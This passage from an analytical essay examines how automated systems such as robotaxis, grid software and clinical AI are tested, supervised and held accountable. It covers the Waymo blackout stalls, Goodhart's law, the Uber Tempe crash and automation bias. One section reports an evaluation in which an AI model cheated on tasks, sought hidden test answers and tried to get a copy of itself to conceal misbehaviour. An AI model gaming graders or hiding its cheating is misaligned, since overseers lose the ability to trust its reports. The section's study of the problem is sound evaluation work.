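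SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA warns that its records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, and the agency says it can't fully separate the effect of the driverless cars from that of the blackout.

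During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the company wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car. Without the staffing ratio, the city can't work out how large a surge the system could handle next time.

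Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the company was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars with information about a regional outage don't need to request confirmation at each dark traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it may help little in an earthquake that also blocks roads or cuts the mobile network.

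Stopped cars affect Waymo's crash rate only if they are in a collision, but they can delay an ambulance long enough for a patient to die.

### Correlated failure

Human drivers also sometimes freeze at dark intersections, but they rarely all do so at once for the same reason. If a city has 1,000 drivers and each has a 1% chance of stopping in the road on any given evening, on average 10 will stop.

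If the drivers fail independently, the number who stop each evening stays close to 10, and it exceeds 25 on fewer than one evening in 10,000. Suppose instead that all 1,000 rely on the same remote office, which breaks down on one evening in a hundred. All of them stop on that evening, and none stop on the other 99. The average is still 10 and each driver still has a 1% chance of stopping, so a score based on either number would be the same for both cities.

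The difference matters because the harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars. If tow trucks can clear 50 cars an hour, clearing 10 cars takes 12 minutes and clearing 1,000 takes 20 hours. Ambulances can drive around a few stopped cars, but not if there is one at every intersection.

Failures don't have to be perfectly linked to cause trouble. If *n* drivers each stop with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always stop together), then

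variance of the number of stops = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows how far the number typically strays from the average. With 1,000 drivers and a 1% chance, the standard deviation is about 3 when ρ is 0, about 10 when ρ is 0.01, and about 100 when ρ is 1. A tiny correlation would be almost impossible to notice in tests of a few cars, but the formula multiplies it by the size of the fleet.

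Waymo's cars share software and remote staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that they can also block one another, so freeing one car may require moving another first. He suggests that this is hard to fix if the system treats each car as independent.

A large fleet adds little evidence about shared failures, as with the copies of one fault detector in an ice storm. Waymo's 271 million miles include very few citywide blackouts. A utility that replaces the dispatchers in ten control rooms with one model also creates a shared cause of failure. The model may make fewer mistakes than the dispatchers did, but a mistake that one dispatcher would have made in one region could now happen in all ten.

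A single cause can make many people fail at once, too. Fog can cause a pile-up, and dispatchers trained from the same faulty manual may all make the same error. But drivers vary in what they notice and how they react, and a driver at a traffic light that has lost power doesn't have to wait for someone in an office to reply.

### Whether waiting costs lives

Defenders of robotaxis can accept all this and reply that preventing injuries matters more than preventing traffic jams. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known case against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled different release dates for driverless cars and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would generally save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, because waiting leaves more of the driving to people, who crash more often.

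Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even if the true number were half that, it would be more than 400. In its filing, SFMTA attributes serious delays to the cars that stopped during the blackout, but no deaths or injuries. On this evidence, San Francisco would be wrong to conclude from the blackout that people should take over the driving again.

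More traffic could cancel part of the gain, since cheap and pleasant taxis encourage people to travel more. But if robotaxis have 18% of the human injury-crash rate, injuries would rise only if more than about five and a half robotaxi miles replaced each mile of human driving. Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles without passengers, or roughly two miles for each passenger mile, so they are probably well within that limit.

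The argument against waiting is weaker for failures that affect many cars at once. Its estimate of harm is a crash rate multiplied by the miles driven, which works for crashes that happen one at a time. SFMTA is worried about an earthquake in which stalled cars block evacuation routes while gas leaks start fires. Nobody can estimate the harm from such a failure using Waymo's miles so far, and that harm would grow with the fleet.

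Waymo also resumed service in most areas the day after the blackout and changed its procedures while the cars kept driving, so it didn't have to choose between operating and waiting. The city asked for emergency plans that the company tests with local agencies, data on where and how long cars stop, and requirements that increase with the size of the fleet. It didn't ask the state to remove the cars. The burden of these measures would be far smaller than the harm from giving up the reduction in injuries, so the argument against waiting doesn't justify refusing them.

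## What happens when the metric becomes a target

Regulators and customers judge robotaxi companies by their published figures, so the companies have a reason to improve the figures as well as the driving. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975, when he observed that statistical patterns in the money supply tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. The general form, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

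A metric can become misleading as a target in at least three ways. A buyer who picks the highest of many noisy scores will overestimate the winner, even if everyone is honest. A developer can improve whatever the test counts and neglect the rest. For example, a developer could have raised a detector's score under point adjustment by scattering alarms. And a capable AI system may find a way to get the score without doing the task.

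### Picking the winner of a noisy test

Imagine that a utility tests ten fault detectors, each of which would get 90% of cases right in the long run. The test has 225 cases, so chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points. The utility buys the detector with the highest score. With ten independent scores, the highest is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average:

expected top score = 90 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 93

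If the utility's current software also gets 90% right, the manager expects a three-point gain that won't happen. When the new detector gets 90% right in service, the manager may attribute the drop to distribution shift.

The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. The best of two such detectors would score about 91 on average, and the best of a hundred about 95. A vendor can therefore gain several points by training a hundred versions of one product and submitting the luckiest. Testing every candidate on the same cases reduces the effect, because an easy set of cases raises all the scores together. A larger test also helps, but halving the noise takes four times as many cases.

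Choosing by score still makes sense if the detectors really differ. If their true scores also had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's expected score would be about 94.4 and its expected true score about 92.2, so about half its lead over the average would be real.

The remedy is to retest the winner on new cases and use only the second score to estimate the gain. In the original example, that score would average 90. But if the vendor can keep submitting revised versions until one passes, the retest will also favor versions that score well by chance.

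### Counting interventions by test drivers

Companies that test self-driving cars usually have an operator at the wheel who takes over when the car gets into trouble. Each takeover is called an intervention, or disengagement, and California requires companies with testing permits to report their disengagements every year. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018, a 50% reduction in the rate, and said that such reports help the state understand how well a self-driving car is doing its job.

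Like a crash rate, the distance between interventions depends heavily on the route. In one week of March 2017, Uber's cars went about 0.67 miles between interventions on one Arizona route and 1.3 miles on another, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. A company could nearly double its figure by moving its cars to the easier route. Fortune (2017) noted in Uber's defence that many of its miles were in urban Pittsburgh, arguably a harder place to drive than a California highway.

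The count also depends on what the company leaves out. For 2016, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, reported 124 disengagements, or about one per 5,000 miles. Its report said it had excluded many thousands of others, most of which it considered routine. If it had excluded 5,000, the full rate would have been about one per 120 miles. Cruise reported 18.5 disengagements of all kinds per 1,000 miles, or one every 54 miles. A year later, Lee (2018) put Cruise's rate at one safety-related disengagement every 1,250 miles. Cruise's cars may have improved a great deal, but we can't tell how much from these two figures, because the first includes all disengagements and the second only safety-related ones.

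The most dangerous way to raise the average distance between takeovers is for operators to intervene less. If an operator takes over 80 times in 1,000 miles, the average is 12.5 miles. If she doesn't take over in four of those cases, where the need was doubtful, the average rises to 13.2 miles, although the car drives exactly as before and people on the road have less protection.

Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager, later called miles per disengagement a bad measure of progress and meaningless for safety. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports his allegation that companies inflate it to look more advanced. After its fatal crash, Uber also rejected the figure as a measure of overall safety. In a statement to Time, which the forum post *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance* reproduces, Uber said the same software could produce very different results depending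 on where and how the company tested it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian.

Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention before the crash there, according to company documents described in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018). Retellings such as Boing Boing's (2018) misreported the target as the average the cars achieved. Waymo's figure for California was nearly 5,600 miles per intervention, but differences in roads and counting make the comparison unreliable.

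The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them.

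The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity. The company told investigators it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and in that case it was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian.

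Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB accepted that suppressing some actions can be technically reasonable in a system that produces false alarms, but objected that Uber had removed one safeguard after another and was relying on the operator.

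Until autumn 2017, each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that using one operator allowed it to run more test cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) relays a report that some employees had raised safety concerns about the switch to one operator.

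Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car that night. According to records, a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures to keep them alert. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The agency also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

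### What the evidence says about motive

The case that targets shaped Uber's decisions comes mostly from journalists and former employees. The investigators' statement of cause doesn't mention a target for interventions. In late 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former members of the self-driving unit and saw internal emails. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency actions. Managers were also preparing a demonstration ride for the new chief executive, who they feared might close the unit.

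The timing is suggestive, but the engineers gave safety as the reason. They wrote in their email that sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers, so it was better to rely on the operator. Some employees suspected that managers wanted a smoother ride to impress the chief executive, while others blamed poor communication between teams. The 13-mile target is a weaker explanation. Suppressing hard braking might avoid some takeovers caused by false alarms, but it would also leave operators to take over in real emergencies.

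The link between targets and the loss of the second operator is better supported, because Uber said the change let it run more cars. Business Insider says the change let Uber log more miles without doubling the number of drivers. Miller had urged Uber to put more than one operator in each car. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also said Uber could have cut its test fleet by as much as 85% and still collected the safety data it needed.

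In a safety report after the crash, Uber said some of its ways of measuring progress had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider. If managers focus too much on miles the car drives without help, employees may feel pressure not to take control when they should. There is no evidence that this pressure affected Vasquez, who was looking away from the road. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, but Uber said it was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

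### Who was prosecuted

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it had another Arizona county decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation, but her letter gave no reasons (Polk, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reports. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show and said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

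### AI agents that score without doing the task

At Uber, any pressure from the targets could affect results only by influencing people. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, can exploit a flawed score directly. An agent told to reduce the number of active alarms in a control room could raise the alarm thresholds without fixing any equipment. Developers often train such agents by rewarding them when an automatic grader accepts their work, which also rewards any trick the grader fails to detect.

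The evaluation organisation METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

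The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. If a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure and 70% when it counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives three successes in six, or 50%. This can bias the result, because the model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

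METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It doubts that the model is far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other benchmark scores OpenAI shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A buyer who compared models by time horizon could therefore rank this one very differently depending on the scoring rule.

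An infrastructure operator should normally count cheating as failure, because it needs the work done within the rules. Counting it this way may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Even an accurate 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, would not show that an agent is fit for control work, because the operator needs to know how reliably the agent can repeat a success.

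A lower cheating rate in a later model would be hard to interpret because METR can count only the cheating it detects. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a developer trains a model to avoid setting off the detector, the detection rate becomes a target too, and the model may learn to hide its cheating. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, where signs of cheating may appear. METR's report wasn't fully independent, since OpenAI had to approve its publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result of that review.

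### Making targets harder to game

Targets also improve systems. Without a number to aim at, engineers can't easily tell whether last month's changes helped, and managers may go by whichever demonstration impressed them most. Even a flawed count can be informative. At one disengagement per 120 miles, Google's cars would still probably have been well ahead of Uber's. Waymo went on to build a strong record on injury crashes, so years of reporting disengagements evidently didn't prevent real progress.

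Hidden tests make it harder for vendors to design to the test. A utility can keep its test cases secret, run the vendor's software itself and report only whether it passed, which gives the vendor little to tune against. Replacing the cases regularly limits the damage if some leak. But new cases make scores harder to compare from year to year, and a utility with records of only four ice storms can't keep finding new cases. With AI agents, the utility also has to prevent the agent from accessing the answers, since GPT-5.6 Sol went looking for information about tests that METR had hidden.

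Secrecy doesn't help with counts from daily operation, such as miles between interventions, because the people who produce the count know what is being counted. A company can instead have independent reviewers look through recordings for moments when the operator should have taken over but didn't. More miles between interventions is an improvement only if these missed takeovers aren't becoming more common.

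Uber told Business Insider that it had ended milestone-based bonuses, which it said only a few people had received, and promised to find other measures of progress. When it resumed testing in December 2018, its software could brake in an emergency even when braking would only soften the impact, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system alerted the operator at the wheel if they looked away from the road for several seconds.

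## How well people supervise a machine that is usually right

When Uber put second operators and driver-facing cameras in its test cars, it assumed that an attentive person would catch the machine's mistakes. Infrastructure operators assume the same when they accept a system tested on a narrow metric because someone in the control room can overrule it. Developers often present this human in the loop as a safeguard, but *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that the strongest research on the subject contradicts this.

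A supervisor can make up for a weak test only under certain conditions:

- She has time to check a decision before it takes effect. Waymo's overloaded remote staff did not during the San Francisco blackout.
- She has information that the machine lacks, or another way to test its answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of air traffic software that fails to resolve a conflict between aircraft because it lacks something the controller knows.
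- She has the skill to find a better decision herself.
- She has the authority to overrule the machine, and her employer doesn't punish her when an override turns out to be unnecessary.
- She has a reason to doubt this particular decision, because she can't investigate all of them.

If the machine is right 999 times in 1,000, the people supervising it will rarely have a reason to doubt it. They will also get little practice doing the job themselves.

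### Wrong advice and misplaced trust in silence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, over other evidence. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A dispatcher makes an error of commission by carrying out a bad switching recommendation, and an error of omission by ignoring a line's rising temperature because no alarm has sounded.

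Complacency means checking less and less because the machine has usually been right. A complacent dispatcher could still spot a mistake if she looked, but one who has lost her skill may look and miss it. Uber's cameras can help with complacency but not with lost skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

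| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Of the suggestions after the first ten, 30% were wrong, so the experiment can't show how people treat a machine that is almost never wrong, which they would have even less reason to question.

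People can also make mistakes when a machine flags nothing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes an earlier study in which a computer marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Some of the people reading the mammograms took no action when the computer missed an abnormality. In ambiguous cases, some treated the lack of a mark as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination.

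### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the control of industrial plants, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong.

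Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but after years of only watching, she may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced operator does. She also starts without knowing what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An emergency leaves no time for that, and because the situation is unusual, the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

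Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

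Bainbridge's most important objection is that even a skilled and alert supervisor has "an impossible task". If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the supervisor can't reliably judge whether the computer's decisions are correct, only whether they look acceptable.

The damage to supervision may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand. Swissgrid is in a similar position today. Its staff know what a sensible control-energy order looks like because they placed the orders themselves before the autopilot did, but a dispatcher who joins in 2035 may never have placed one.

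### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a machine makes one error in every 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves 0.1 per 1,000 decisions. If the reviewer catches only 30% because errors are so rare, 0.7 remain. A vendor who assumed the 90% rate would be promising customers a system with one-seventh as many uncaught errors as the one they get.

A system that recalculates dispatch every five minutes and makes an error in one of every 1,000 calculations makes about 105 errors a year. A reviewer who catches 90% of them would miss about 11, and one who catches 30% would miss about 74.

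A more accurate machine can therefore leave more errors uncaught. If a machine erred four times in 1,000, often enough to keep the reviewer alert and catching 90% of the errors, only 0.4 errors per 1,000 would remain. The catch rates here are illustrative, and real ones can't be worked out from the machine's test score.

Reviewers also sometimes overrule decisions that were right. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions she spoils, then

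errors left = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

If the machine's error rate *e* is one in 1,000, a reviewer who wrongly overturns one in 1,000 correct decisions adds about as many errors as the machine makes by itself. Even if she catches 90% of the machine's errors, the total rises from 1 to about 1.1 per 1,000 decisions. If she catches only 30%, it rises to about 1.7.

The formula counts all errors equally, so its result isn't enough reason for the operator to dismiss her. Most unnecessary overrides might cost a few hundred euros in balancing, while one of the errors she catches could have blacked out a town.

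### When a person and an AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The results below are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means people and AI together did worse.

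| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually improved people's decisions, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

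When the AI was stronger than the person, adding the person generally lowered performance. This is a serious problem for the argument for delegation, which starts from a test in which the machine beat people. A defender of automation could conclude, without contradiction, that the machine should decide alone, but could then no longer offer human supervision as an answer to doubts about the test.

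However, the experiments are a weak basis for removing supervisors. They mostly measured average performance, but a control room needs its supervisor for rare and severe failures. A dispatcher may be worse than the software on average but better when a repair crew has just reported pylon damage that isn't in the software's data. If so, the finding that pairing people with software improves results where the people are stronger is a reason to direct her attention to such cases.

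The results also varied greatly between experiments, many of which used students or online workers. The better of two noisy scores tends to be too high, as with the best of the utility's ten fault detectors, so the average loss may be somewhat smaller than it appears.

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Dividing the task between the person and the AI is promising but almost untested. Only three experiments did this, and the pairs did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative.

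### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

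With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% for unaided examinations in the same months but no better than the doctors' rate before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already lowered the unaided rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

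The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because the patients in the two periods differed. Some of the known differences, such as the larger share of men in the second period, should have raised the detection rate, and the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. But the workload also rose, from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. If the doctors hurried, they could have missed adenomas without losing any skill. The study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the endoscope, which might have shown whether they hurried.

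Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI left the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. That would be closer to complacency, and perhaps easier to reverse.

A larger study in Japan found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy units, comparing 4,712 matched patients. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

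Regular practice without AI can't by itself explain the difference. The hospital's AI-free rooms kept its doctors in practice, but the Polish doctors also did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths. Doctors in the study found larger adenomas more often in examinations without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. Because the study was observational, unmeasured differences between the patients could also explain the result. The adenoma detection rate would not reveal such a distraction, since it counts a tiny adenoma as much as a large one.

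### Taking over in air traffic control

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how the degree of automation affects people's performance when they return to manual control. They trained 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task. Half had software that highlighted aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the students decided whether to act. The other half had software that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

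Students who had only the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster. This fits an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over after a failure.

Griffiths and colleagues also found that students resolved fewer missed conflicts when they were more tired or busier than usual, and more when they trusted the automation more than usual. In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, higher trust had slowed people down. Telling operators to trust the machine less is therefore not a reliable remedy.

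The software in this experiment failed about once every 15 minutes, whereas a supervisor in a real control room might wait weeks for a failure. The participants were also students with an hour of practice, which makes them a poor substitute for controllers with years of experience.

### How little is known about real control rooms

Professionals are hard to recruit for experiments. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested 20 professional air traffic controllers, mainly to relate brain activity to performance, and got usable data from 17. In one eight-minute phase, the software marked conflicts as handled when they were not. This is a realistic test of misplaced trust, but all the controllers did this phase last, so fatigue could also have affected the results. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using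 sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, which concerns nuclear plants, used 23 male college students because licensed operators' shifts and training make them hard to recruit.

Operating experience is scarce too. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in service automates controllers' decisions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe AI decision support in transmission-grid control rooms as still at an early stage. Swissgrid's autopilot does act in a real control room, but the savings the company reports don't show how many of the autopilot's mistakes the operators catch.

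*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reported that an AI adviser in a simulated process control room reduced operators' perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation. Both could help in an emergency. But workload also falls if operators stop checking the advice, so a buyer would need to know how they respond when the advice is wrong.

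### Warnings of low confidence

One way to help supervisors is to tell them which decisions to doubt. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and colleagues for a power-grid agent that alerts the operator in advance when the agent has low confidence in its next action.

Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions. It flags 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and these include 70 of the errors. About one in 14 of the decisions the reviewer examines is wrong, so she has good reason to stay alert. If she catches 90% of the flagged errors and ignores everything else, 37 errors remain, or 0.37 per 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who looks at all 100,000 decisions and catches 30% of the errors leaves 70, nearly twice as many.

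*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes interviews with pilots who said they would not trust AI blindly but rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation. It also reports an experiment in which people's over-reliance on AI grew with repeated use, even when each session was short.

Experiments on showing people the machine's confidence have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), once people could see how confident the AI was, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect across their collection of experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no such benefit, possibly because its participants had only one task and enough time to check the advice. In earlier experiments where graded alarms did help, people had another task to do at the same time,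 as control room staff usually do.

Such warnings are useful only if the machine reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. In the example, the warnings missed 30 of the 100 errors. When conditions differ from those in its training data, a model can be wrong and still report high confidence, so the warnings could miss a much larger share of errors in an ice storm.

### Keeping the skill

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should also cover general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators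 so rarely intervene. A company that counts the saved labour as profit should therefore subtract the cost of this training.

Bainbridge argued for drills but did not test them in an experiment, and the colonoscopy studies give conflicting results on whether regular unaided work is enough to maintain performance. Drills can also measure how many errors a reviewer catches. If trainers plant 30 errors in simulated shifts, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate will find about 27 and one with a 30% rate about 9, so even a small test can reveal the difference. Trainers should plant errors only in the simulator, because Bainbridge warned that increasing the computer's failures in service would destroy the operators' trust. People who know they are in a drill will probably look harder than on an ordinary night shift, so the measured rate is best treated as an upper limit.

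## Who answers for a decision a machine makes

The last premise of the argument for delegation is that a company can hand over responsibility along with a task. Suppose a grid company lets software order control energy without approval, as Swissgrid does. One evening the software orders too little, and the company has to cut off 4,000 homes for two hours. The software had outscored the dispatchers in every test, and a manager says the company had "delegated responsibility" for balancing to it. That phrase conflates five different things.

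| Part of responsibility | In the control room | What the test score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Working out how much control energy to order | Evidence of how well the software does it |
| Authority to decide | Permission to send orders up to a certain volume and price | A reason to give permission, but someone still has to give it and set the ceiling |
| Duty to see it done well | Checking results, testing updates, withdrawing the software if it gets worse | Nothing about who must do this |
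| Accountability afterwards | Explaining the outage to customers and the regulator | Material for the explanation, but nobody to give it |
| Legal liability | Paying compensation or a fine | Possible evidence that the company took care |

Software can do the task, and the company can give it authority by letting the software's orders go out. The other three parts need a person or an organisation, because software can't appear before a regulator or pay compensation. CISA and its partners likewise hold people responsible for functional safety in their joint guidance. If the company doesn't assign these parts, the dispatchers and the vendor may each assume that the other is monitoring the software.

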